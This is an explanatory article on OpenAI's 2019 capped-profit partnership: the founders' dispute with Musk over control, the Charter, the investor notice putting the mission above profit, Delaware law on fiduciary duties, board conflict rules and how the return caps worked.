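# OpenAI's 2019 capped-profit partnership and the clause placing its Charter above investor returns

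## How OpenAI went from donations to a partnership with investors, 2015–2019

In 2019 OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later released ChatGPT, began raising money from investors through a limited partnership called OpenAI LP. Until then OpenAI had been a charity funded by donations. The partnership offered investors and employees a share of any future profits up to a fixed limit, while the charity kept control of the business and a claim on everything above the limit. Investors and employees also signed agreements that put OpenAI's mission before their returns. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

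Much of the evidence about these years comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against the others. Fortune (2026) reported that a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 because it was filed too late, without ruling on its merits. The emails and private notes that emerged in the case were written at the time, but each side chose which ones to present, and the sides still disagree about what they mean.

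### A charity with nothing to sell

Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Sam Altman of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They had concluded that someone other than Google should develop AGI, according to a January 2026 ruling by Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). They set up the laboratory as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc., which OpenAI later began calling OpenAI Nonprofit.

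In the United States, a nonprofit of this sort becomes a charity for tax purposes when the Internal Revenue Service recognises it under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. OpenAI's charity registration gives the date of its recognition as 3 November 2016 (OpenAI, 2017). Donors may then deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In exchange, the organisation may not hand any surplus it earns to its founders, donors or other insiders. As Latsonas (2026) explains in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, a nonprofit therefore cannot have shareholders with a right to its profits or assets, so it cannot raise money by selling shares. It can still pay salaries, charge for its work and own companies that have outside investors, as OpenAI eventually did.

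The founders wrote a ban on private profit into OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a Delaware corporation and fixes its purpose. OpenAI's purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology would benefit the public, OpenAI would seek to open-source it where applicable, and the corporation was not "organized for the private gain of any person". The founders wrote in their founding blog post, which Latsonas quotes, that as a nonprofit they aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's tax filings and found the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in the mission statements from 2016 through 2019, the year OpenAI took on investors.

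The charitable form also determines whom directors must serve. Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for another party or a stated purpose rather than for themselves. Latsonas illustrates it with *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case about two men who leased a property together. As the lease ran out, the landlord offered Salmon a new and more valuable deal, and Salmon took it without telling Meinhard. The court held that Salmon had breached his duty because the opportunity had come to him through the partnership and he owed Meinhard a share in it. Directors of an ordinary company owe their duty to the company and its shareholders. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors must serve its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general do most of the oversight.

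### One billion dollars announced, 133 million received

Before OpenAI launched, Musk's co-founders proposed raising $100 million to start. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion, and in an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* he promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. In December 2015, OpenAI announced that its donors had "committed $1 billion". It received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020, about 13% of the amount announced, according to tax filings cited in its motion for summary judgment (OpenAI, 2025). Musk gave roughly $38 million, which he confirmed on the witness stand, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

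Costs were rising faster than anyone at OpenAI had planned. In 2017 the laboratory was training a system to play the video game Dota 2 and found that a general learning method kept improving as it got more computing power. Sutskever told Musk in a June 2017 update, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, that a large cluster of computers had previously let a laboratory run more experiments at once but could not speed up any single one, so a university group could keep pace with Google. Now hundreds of processors could work together on one experiment, and he estimated that the smallest cluster that could compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

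A month later he asked to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI systems, to 5,000. He estimated that they would cost no more than $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the following year. OpenAI's donations averaged about $27 million a year over five years, so buying and running the processors would have taken around two thirds of that. Sutskever estimated that Google's Brain research group already had around 100,000 such processors. He expected hardware costs to grow exponentially, and thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion in hardware. If the full $1 billion had arrived, it would have covered a tenth of that upper limit.

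Staff were the other expense. A nonprofit cannot offer the stock that technology companies use to recruit. AI Central's *A Billion-Dollar Myth* traces this handicap to OpenAI's founding. In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay.

### The argument over control

By the summer of 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company. Musk had doubted the nonprofit structure from the start, and in November 2015 he had suggested an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it. According to Brockman's account of a meeting in July 2017, Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman sketched a path in which OpenAI would stay a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit in research and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at an unspecified later date. When OpenAI's system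 beat one of the world's best players at one-on-one Dota on 11 August, Musk told the others that this was the "triggering event" for the next step.

The talks then broke down over who would be in charge. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with 50 to 60 per cent of the equity and the right to name four directors, with three seats for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but expected this to change quickly, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence once the board had grown to sixteen. On 15 September his wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit.

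Musk explained at trial that he had to make sure the company went in the right direction and that he was providing almost all the money, Delouya and Gold (2026) reported in *Musk testifies for a second day*. Altman explained that people who run a successful startup rarely give up power over it, and that he did not believe Musk would be an exception. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, also reported Altman's account that when the others asked Musk who would inherit his control, Musk said he had not thought about it much and that it might go to his children.

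Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting Musk's terms. On 20 September they wrote to him and Altman that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They admitted that they had not pressed the issue of control earlier because they had let the prospect of a financial return two or three years away drive their decisions. They were also uneasy about the idea of buying Cerebras, a chip startup, through Tesla. Tesla had a duty to maximise its shareholders' return, they wrote, and that duty was "not aligned with OpenAI's mission". The 2019 agreements addressed this kind of conflict by placing OpenAI's Charter above investor returns.

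Musk answered that day that he had had enough. He said the others could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman gave a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director who worked for Musk.

Brockman's private notes are hard to reconcile with what Musk was hearing. After a meeting with Musk on 6 November, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a benefit corporation, and that if they converted three months after professing commitment to the nonprofit, "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting without him. But the notes don't show a settled plan, and in January 2018 Brockman was still arguing that OpenAI should try its best to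 remain a nonprofit, since its biggest tool was "the moral high ground". Musk's position is also difficult, because he had sought a for-profit company with himself at its head. He testified that he could accept one "as long as it was a subsidiary of the nonprofit" and did not become "the main event". The company OpenAI later created was, on paper, a subsidiary of the nonprofit.

After the September breakdown, Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow", but the others declined. They also considered selling cryptocurrency to the public but dropped the idea. Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018. At trial, OpenAI's lawyer suggested that he left because the others had blocked him from taking control, while Musk said he wanted to focus on his other companies (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this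 week*). He kept paying for OpenAI's office space until September 2020.

### The Charter

A few weeks before Musk left, Brockman wrote to him that the people he and Sutskever were meeting to raise funds had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". According to OpenAI's (2025) counterclaims against Musk, the founders estimated that reaching AGI would cost $10 billion, and during 2018 the board considered what kind of organisation could attract that much.

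OpenAI published its Charter in the same year. The Charter is a statement of the principles by which OpenAI means to pursue its mission, and is separate from its certificate of incorporation, which lawyers often call a "charter". In it, OpenAI said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It promised to use any influence it gained over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to limit conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could get in the way of broad benefit. That promise would matter more once some of those people had money at stake.

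The most demanding promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain, a campaign over OpenAI's later restructuring, calls this the "stop-and-assist commitment". The reasoning is that laboratories in a close race have little time for safety work. Keeping the promise could require a charity to give up its own ambitions, and a company with investors to give up their returns as well. When OpenAI (2019) announced the partnership, it said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation even if investors received reduced payouts or none.

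The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI turned out, and this aim cost the most money to pursue.

### The partnership

In March 2018, within weeks of Musk's resignation, Altman shared with Microsoft a plan for a commercial venture in AI training hardware and services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an internal message whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plan. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

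OpenAI chose a limited partnership, in which a general partner manages everything. The limited partners have a financial stake but no power to manage, and they can ordinarily lose no more than they have put in. Most of their rights come from the partnership agreement, a private contract whose terms the founders have considerable freedom to set. An ordinary company that sells enough shares eventually hands over control, because shareholders usually elect the directors, but limited partners buy a claim on profits without that vote. OpenAI could therefore make an entity controlled by its nonprofit the general partner, and make every investor and every employee with a stake a limited partner.

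Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP on 31 August 2018, according to the ruling on FindLaw, and Musk did not respond. OpenAI formed the partnership in Delaware on 19 September, almost six months before telling the public. That December, Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The parties still dispute how fully OpenAI informed Musk of its plans. He received a draft of the announcement on 6 March 2019, and on the day it was published he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the limit on profits or how much the nonprofit was handing over.

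When OpenAI announced the partnership on 11 March 2019, it said that around 100 people, "most of our staff", worked there on AI capabilities, safety and policy. OpenAI's representative later testified that all the employees had moved to the partnership, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property that the nonprofit had developed. OpenAI Nonprofit, which had previously done the research itself, kept some educational programmes and policy work, and the power to govern the partnership.

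Its board had three members who worked for the partnership (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five outside directors (Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Tasha McCauley and Zilis). OpenAI named two of its first investors, the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation, so one outside director had a link to an investor from the beginning. OpenAI planned to focus on developing new technology, so the investors were not buying into a product. It hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to make a return.

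According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft and others were unwilling to give billions as charity and wanted an investment that could pay them back. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to put $1 billion into OpenAI LP, more than seven times what OpenAI collected in donations over five years. In return it received an interest in the partnership with rights to as much as $20 billion of its profits. Under a second agreement, Microsoft would build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and become the only supplier of cloud computing to both the partnership and the nonprofit. It also obtained an exclusive licence to commercialise one of the models for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source it. At that point the nonprofit's certificate still contained the founders' undertaking to seek to open-source their technology. In April 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate to state that the corporation's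 purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and replaced the open-source wording with an undertaking to seek to distribute the technology.

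## What the agreement told investors and whom it put first

Everyone who took a stake in OpenAI LP, as an investor or as an employee, signed paperwork that began with a notice in a large purple box. By signing, investors accepted that the business did not exist to make them money and that they might never receive a payment. OpenAI reproduced the box when it announced the partnership in March 2019, and *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) transcribes its five sentences.

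### The purple box

The notice begins with the partnership's purpose, which was to advance the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that safe AGI "is developed and benefits all of humanity". Limited partners in OpenAI LP agreed to this purpose in advance, whereas investors in an ordinary business can usually assume that it exists to make money for its owners and can object if the managers pursue something else. OpenAI Nonprofit did not write this mission into its own certificate of incorporation until April 2020, after the first investors had joined.

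The next clause gives the general partner's duty to the mission, and to the principles in the Charter, precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit". The general partner manages the partnership, so investors give up the first claim on its loyalty. The clause matters only when the mission and profit conflict. The general partner then does not have to weigh the investors' loss against the gain to the mission, as the directors of a public benefit corporation must. OpenAI wrote more bluntly in its announcement that the Charter came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

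The clause is narrower than the announcement suggests, because it covers only the obligation to make a profit and does not mention promises OpenAI might make in other contracts. For example, OpenAI promised in its 2019 agreements with Microsoft that the deal would not breach its obligations to anyone else, according to the ruling on FindLaw. The notice to investors would not have settled whether OpenAI could later withhold, for safety reasons, the model it had licensed to Microsoft.

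OpenAI then warned that the partnership "may never make a profit" and that the general partner had no obligation to make one. Without this warning, an investor could accept that the mission came first but still argue that the general partner had to pursue profit whenever the mission was not at stake. The warning also makes the priority clause look redundant, since without an obligation to make a profit, the mission has nothing to take precedence over. Lawyers often overlap terms like this so that if a court reads one narrowly, the other still applies.

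The general partner could also put any or all of the cash flow into research and related expenses, "without any obligation to the Limited Partners". It decided when to distribute money, so the partnership could earn profits for years without paying investors anything, and they would have no right to demand a payout. OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, so it would probably keep having reasons to reinvest.

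The notice cites Section 6.4 of the "Operating Entity's Limited Partnership Agreement" for details. This suggests that investors held their interests in one partnership while another partnership ran the business under its own agreement. Section 6.4 probably contains the binding terms that the notice summarises, along with any exceptions to them, but OpenAI did not publish it with the notice.

### The donation warning came later

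OpenAI's best-known warning to investors appears in a later document. On 28 December 2022, OpenAI formed a limited liability company, OpenAI Global, LLC. Such a company has members instead of partners, and its operating agreement works much like a partnership agreement. The ruling on FindLaw describes OpenAI Global as a replacement for OpenAI LP through which investors could hold their stakes. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI Global.

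OpenAI kept most of the 2019 notice for the new company but added warnings above it. It told investors that investing was high-risk and that they could lose what they had put in. It also said it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Aprill and colleagues, who quote these lines from the operating agreement, consider the risk warning conventional and the comparison with a donation much less common.

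The 2019 notice does not contain the donation warning. Rose Chan Loui, one of the three lawyers who transcribed the notice, mentions the warning elsewhere when describing the structure OpenAI adopted in 2019, but she does not date it. OpenAI Global's version cannot be older than the end of 2022, when that company was created. The idea behind the warning goes back to at least March 2019, when Altman sent Musk a draft announcement describing a structure where "investors are clear that they should never expect a profit", according to the ruling on FindLaw.

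The warning advised investors to think of an investment in OpenAI Global as a gift, but unlike donors, they had a claim on profits, up to a cap. The warning would probably matter most as evidence if an investor sued OpenAI for misleading them about their prospects, since OpenAI could point to the comparison with a gift. The remark about money also describes a risk that an ordinary warning would not cover. Even if OpenAI succeeded completely and paid its investors in full, the money might by then be worth less to them than they had expected.

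The new notice also changed who owes the duty to the mission, from the general partner in 2019 to "the Company" under OpenAI Global's agreement. OpenAI used the same wording in the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023) of Aestas, LLC, a company whose members were largely OpenAI staff. The notice on the cover of that agreement has no donation warning.

| | OpenAI LP, 2019 | OpenAI Global, LLC, formed in December 2022 | Aestas, LLC, April 2023 |
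|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty to the mission and Charter | The general partner | The company | The company |
| Who has no claim on reinvested cash | Limited partners | Members | Members |
| Donation warning in the notice | No | Yes | No |

The change could matter in a dispute. Those who run a business normally owe fiduciary duties to it and its owners. The 2019 notice named the general partner, which would otherwise have owed such duties to investors. The newer clause covers the company's duty, which makes it less clear what the company's manager owes. Not For Private Gain (2025), in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, read the newer wording as a contractual change that made the company's fiduciary duties match those of the nonprofit. That reading makes sense, because a company can act only through the people who run it. But the rest of the operating agreement,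 which the letter notes is not public, could confirm or limit that reading.

Even in 2019, OpenAI gave two versions of who owed the duty to advance the Charter's aims. Its announcement described this as the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation", next to a notice that placed the duty on the general partner.

### Why Delaware law permits this

OpenAI could write these terms because it had organised the business in Delaware, first as a limited partnership and then as a limited liability company. By default, a general partner there owes the partnership and its limited partners fiduciary duties of loyalty and reasonable care. Delaware law allows a partnership agreement to expand, restrict or eliminate these duties (6 Del. C. § 17-1101), and allows the same for limited liability companies (§ 18-1101).

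The founders of a Delaware corporation have less freedom than the founders of a partnership. They can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty to the company or its shareholders. If OpenAI had set up a corporation with ordinary shareholders, it would have been harder to tell the directors that investors came second.

OpenAI replaced the general partner's duties to investors with a duty to the mission and the Charter. This restricts what investors can demand and, at least on paper, what the general partner can do for itself. Many investment funds come close to removing the manager's duties to investors without replacing them, which leaves the manager free to pursue its own interests within the terms of the contract.

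Every contract in Delaware includes an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which the parties cannot remove. Courts apply it more narrowly than its name suggests. They use it to fill gaps with terms the parties would clearly have agreed to if they had thought of them, and to stop one side from using its discretion in bad faith to deprive the other of what it bargained for. They do not use it to overturn what the contract expressly allows. An investor who agreed that OpenAI could reinvest all its cash could not rely on the covenant to demand a share of that cash.

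OpenAI also had a tax reason to put the mission first. A charity that goes into business with private investors risks losing its tax exemption if the business serves them instead of its charitable purpose. Aprill and colleagues compare the partnership with a venture that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruled on in 2004, in which a university formed a teacher-training company with a maker of interactive training videos. Each side owned half and chose three of the six directors, but only the university could approve the curriculum, materials and instructors, and set the standard for completing the course. The IRS decided that the venture did not endanger the university's exemption.

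OpenAI followed that ruling's guidance, although the ruling did not bind its partnership. In its tax return, OpenAI Nonprofit described the partnership agreement as requiring the business "to give priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits for the other participants". The agreement also barred activities that would jeopardise the exemption, and required any contract with the nonprofit to be on market terms or terms better for the nonprofit. The purple box mentions neither of these restrictions. OpenAI has not published the agreement, so the return is useful evidence of its terms, although it is OpenAI's own description.

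The comparison is limited because the teacher training was an insubstantial part of the university's activities, while OpenAI moved nearly all of its work into the partnership. If the partnership had served its investors first, the nonprofit would have had little other charitable activity.

### From the nonprofit's board to the business

The priority clause would have had little effect if investors could have replaced the partnership's manager, known as the general partner, with one more interested in profit. OpenAI prevented this by keeping the nonprofit in charge of that role. In its announcement, OpenAI said the general partner was OpenAI Nonprofit itself. Aprill and colleagues instead describe the general partner as OpenAI GP LLC, a company the nonprofit owned. The announcement may have simplified the arrangement, but under either description the nonprofit's board had ultimate control.

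OpenAI GP later managed OpenAI Global as well, so the board controlled both entities through one company, regardless of how much of either the nonprofit owned. This gave the board more control than a majority shareholder has over a corporation. A shareholder can elect directors and sometimes remove them, but the directors run the company. Not For Private Gain quotes a Delaware Supreme Court opinion that describes shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect", and contrasts that control with the nonprofit's right to manage OpenAI's business itself.

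According to the letter, OpenAI needed both this control and the priority clause. The nonprofit's directors already had a legal duty to its charitable purpose. Control through OpenAI GP let them act on that duty in the business, and the clause kept the business from owing investors a conflicting duty to maximise profit. The board might have been unable to make the business follow the clause without that control. If the clause had been missing, any costly decision made for the mission could have led to a claim that the manager had betrayed the investors.

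In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) found only one earlier company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's after Unilever bought it in 2000, whose directors could override investors in this way for a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests. Charitable bodies also control the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, but their missions largely coincide with what investors want. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors. Fried and Reiter add that even if such directors owe investors some fiduciary duties, those duties do not stop them from putting the mission ahead of profit.

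The paperwork also shows how much of this authority passed through the chief executive. OpenAI GP signed the 2023 agreement of Aestas, LLC both as the company's manager and on behalf of its members, as their attorney-in-fact (a party authorized to sign for them). Altman signed each time as chief executive of OpenAI GP. The nonprofit's board was supposed to supervise him, but he signed for the entity through which it controlled the business and for the staff who held stakes in the business.

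### Which directors could vote

OpenAI allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's board to hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the interests of limited partners might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts to investors and employees.

No more than three of the eight directors OpenAI announced in March 2019 could hold stakes in the partnership. Three of the eight worked for the partnership, and OpenAI did not explain whether the investment by Hoffman's foundation counted as a stake for him. If it did, and if all three employees also had stakes, four directors would have held stakes, one more than the rule allowed.

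Chan Loui points out that OpenAI defined independent directors narrowly, as those without equity in the for-profit business. A director could work for an investor or a supplier, or be a close friend of the chief executive, and still count as independent. The rule covered the most direct financial conflict and left the others to the directors' general duty of loyalty to the nonprofit.

The voting rule also depended on someone recognising a conflict. A vote on a payout is an obvious conflict, but a vote on releasing a new model is harder to classify, because the release could increase the value of a director's stake without paying that director anything. OpenAI did not say who would decide whether such a vote involved a conflict. It also did not say whether the rule was in the partnership agreement or in the nonprofit's bylaws. If it was only in the bylaws, investors might have had no contractual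 right to insist on it, and the board might have been able to change it.

### When safety costs investors money

Suppose OpenAI LP has finished a model and expects to earn $500 million from it in the first year. Its safety researchers find that the model gives useful help to people planning cyberattacks. The directors with no financial stake in the partnership vote to delay the release for a year while the researchers fix the problem. A competitor then releases a similar model and wins most of the customers. An investor who put in $10 million sues after the investment loses half its value.

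An investor in an ordinary partnership might argue that the general partner had been disloyal by sacrificing the partners' money to benefit strangers, but OpenAI's investors had agreed to that order of priorities. A claim that the general partner had broken a promise to make money would also fail, because it had made no such promise. If investors claimed that OpenAI had hidden the risk, its lawyers would point to the warning in the purple box. Investors also could not vote the directors out.

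The implied covenant would help the investor only if the directors had behaved worse. If the researchers had found nothing dangerous, and the directors had invented a safety problem to help a rival that one of them partly owned, a court could find that the directors had used their discretion in bad faith. The investor had accepted losses for the sake of the mission, and this loss would have nothing to do with the mission. But the investor would have to prove bad faith, and a director who sincerely overestimated a danger would be in a much better position than one who made it up.

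Investors could also sue if OpenAI broke a promise that the notice left intact. For example, if OpenAI distributed profits, it would have to follow the shares set in the agreement. The notice allowed OpenAI to keep cash in the business for research, but not to pay one investor what it owed another.

The 2023 agreement of Aestas, LLC placed further limits on employees. Members could not transfer their interests without the company's consent. When OpenAI organised a sale of staff units, the manager decided who could take part, how many units they could sell and at what price. Anyone who withdrew from the company had 60 days to sign a general release of legal claims against it, and those who did not sign lost all their units, even those already earned. Former members could not inspect the company's books. Once a year, they could pay an independent accounting firm to check whether they had received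 the distributions they were due, but the firm could tell them only whether they had.

These terms mattered because employees' stakes were part of their pay. An employee who thought the board had acted in bad faith might have had to choose between suing over it and keeping the units. The release had to preserve the former member's rights over anything the company did after they left, and over distributions it had failed to make through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The agreement dates from four years after the partnership began, so it does not show what the first employees signed.

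The investor in the example would have had no reason to complain if the board had instead released a dangerous model for the money. The release would have violated the priority clause, but the people it put at risk were not parties to the agreement.

### Who could change the terms

It is unclear whether the exhibits the court released for the 2026 trial include the full partnership agreement. The judge's account of the facts, in the ruling on FindLaw, cites Microsoft's 2019 investment agreement and the draft terms that Altman sent to Musk, but does not quote the priority clause from either.

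The most important question left open without the full text is who could amend the clause. By default, Delaware requires every partner's consent to change a partnership agreement, but the agreement can provide another method. If it let the general partner make changes alone, the nonprofit's board could have weakened the clause whenever it wanted, subject to its duties as a charity's board. If investors also had to agree, they would have had little reason to object to a change that gave their returns more protection. The title of the 2023 agreement of Aestas, LLC shows that OpenAI had amended it at least once. OpenAI GP signed the new version for the members, but that doesn't show whether they had a say.

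The Charter could also change. OpenAI wrote it as a public statement, and the notice refers to it without giving a date or attaching a copy, so if OpenAI had revised it, an investor and the board could have disagreed about whether the old or the new version took precedence.

OpenAI had also told the public that the structure might not last. In the announcement, it wrote that it hoped the arrangement would work until its mission was complete, but that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". It said it was committed to the mission "legally and personally" whatever happened. The partnership and its terms were therefore a way of pursuing the mission that OpenAI could replace. A blog post does not give anyone the legal power to rewrite a contract, but this one makes it harder to argue that OpenAI had publicly promised to keep the 2019 structure for good.

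Less than three years later, in February 2022, Altman shared plans with Microsoft for a restructuring. One objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control", according to the ruling on FindLaw. The stated reason was to reduce "private benefit risk", the danger that a charity ends up serving private interests. Nonprofit control was the most basic part of the 2019 structure, and OpenAI had chosen it partly for much the same reason, to protect the nonprofit's status as a charity.

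## How the cap on investor returns worked

OpenAI called its partnership a "capped-profit" company because it limited investors' returns. Each limited partner agreed in advance to a maximum return, set as a multiple of its investment. Any money left after OpenAI had paid everyone up to their caps belonged to OpenAI Nonprofit.

The multiple applied to everything an investor got back, including the original sum. A $10 million investment with a cap of 100 times would stop paying once the investor had received $1 billion, of which $990 million would be gain. The cap did not entitle the investor to receive that amount.

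### Different investors had different caps

Many accounts of OpenAI, including Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, describe a cap of 100 times the amount invested for all investors. In Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose* (2025), the economist Luigi Zingales and his guest Chan Loui both spoke at times as if all investors had the same cap.

OpenAI offered that multiple only to its first round of investors. When it announced the partnership, OpenAI said it negotiated the cap with each limited partner and expected the multiple to be lower in later rounds "as we make further progress". People who invest before a laboratory has proved much take a bigger risk than later investors, so they can ask for a higher return. Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non profit has ever raised* (2019) correctly applied the figure to OpenAI's "initial funders".

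Microsoft's first investment, $1 billion in July 2019, already had a much lower cap of $20 billion, or 20 times the investment. In 2021 Altman said the cap had fallen to a single-digit multiple, apparently referring to new investors.

Evidence from the 2026 trial fits that description. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on investments of about $13 billion, or about seven times the money invested, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). If the $92 billion included the $20 billion from the 2019 deal, the target for the other $12 billion invested was $72 billion, or six times that amount. This split is inferred from the totals, but the round multiple makes it plausible.

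Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reported that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board called the $92 billion a "target redemption amount". The amount also worked as a cap, because any profits left after OpenAI had paid every investor's target were to go to the nonprofit. Microsoft's cap started at $92 billion, and the 2023 terms let the targets rise each year from 2025.

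The cap covered what Microsoft received as an investor in OpenAI. It did not cover what Microsoft earned from its own customers by selling products built on OpenAI's technology, which it had the right to commercialise. According to a report relayed in Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*, the two companies later agreed to a separate limit on OpenAI's total revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. Those payments were a share of sales before costs, so OpenAI could owe them even in a year when it made a loss.

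OpenAI said in 2019 that employees' returns were capped too. Employees held profit participation units, which gave them a share of profits instead of ordinary stock. OpenAI has not publicly disclosed the caps on these units, according to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026). The same article later mentions a cap of 10 times without giving a source, so that figure is poorly supported.

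It is also unclear what an employee's multiple would apply to. An investor's cap is a multiple of the money paid in, but an employee who received units as pay had paid nothing in. OpenAI would have needed another starting figure, such as the value of the units on the day it granted them. Under the standard schedule in OpenAI's 2023 agreement for Aestas, LLC, employees earned a quarter of their units after one year and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three years. The schedule did not determine how much a unit could pay.

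Brockman testified at the trial that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). By then OpenAI had replaced its capped interests with ordinary shares, so the figure does not show what his cap had been.

### The valuation at which a cap takes effect

How remote a cap of 100 times is depends on what the company was worth when the investor joined. Suppose an investor puts in a sum *I* when the company is worth *V*, counting the new money. The investor then owns a fraction *I*/*V* of the company. If the company later grows to a value *W*, the stake is worth *W* × *I*/*V*. With a multiple of *m*, the cap is *m* × *I*, and the stake reaches it when:

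*W* × *I*/*V* = *m* × *I*, which simplifies to *W* = *m* × *V*

Investors who join at the same valuation with the same cap multiple, *m*, reach their caps when the company is worth *m* times that valuation, regardless of how much each invested.

A company that keeps raising money issues new shares, and each issue leaves the earlier investors with a smaller fraction of the whole. This is called dilution. If later issues reduce an investor's fraction by a proportion *d*, the stake is worth only (1 − *d*) times as much at any given company value. The company then has to grow further before the cap takes effect:

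*W* = *m* × *V* / (1 − *d*)

As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI's first investors had joined at a valuation of $3 billion, a $10 million stake would have been one three-hundredth of the company. Without dilution, the stake would have reached its $1 billion cap when OpenAI was worth $300 billion. If later issues of equity had halved the investor's fraction, OpenAI would have had to be worth $600 billion for the stake to reach the cap.

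OpenAI's valuation has passed both figures. It closed a funding round on 31 March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to National Law Review. At that valuation, the first investors in the example would still be below their cap only if dilution had cut their original share of the company by more than about 65%. If dilution had cut their share by half, they would still be below the cap only if they had joined at a valuation above roughly $4.3 billion.

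The example is simplified, because the real caps applied to cash that OpenAI paid out, whereas a valuation reflects what buyers think the company will earn. An investor's stake could therefore appear to have reached its cap before the investor had received any money. The $852 billion figure also dates from after the 2025 recapitalization removed the caps, and buyers generally pay more for uncapped shares. Valuations can also fall. In October 2026, some investors reduced their commitments to OpenAI's next funding round, and its target fell by $10 billion to about $20 billion, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026).

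Under the formula, the tightness of an investor's cap depended on both their multiple and the company's valuation when they invested. Before dilution, an investor who joined at a $30 billion valuation with a cap of six times would reach it at $180 billion, well below the point where the first investors in the example would reach theirs. An investor who joined at $100 billion with the same multiple would reach the cap at $600 billion, well above that point.

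The cap was also a fixed multiple, so the longer investors waited for their money, the lower their maximum annual return. An investor who receives 100 times the original sum after 10 years earns about 58% a year, while one who receives it after 20 years earns about 26%. For a cap of six times, the figures are about 20% and 9%. If OpenAI took decades to create safe AGI and start making a return, investors with the lower cap might do no better than in the stock market, even if OpenAI paid them in full.

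### How much would have reached the nonprofit

OpenAI said it wanted "most of the value (monetary or otherwise)" it created to benefit everyone, and it called the cap an important first step. It expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe investors and employees. In that case, even a generous cap would leave most of the money for the nonprofit.

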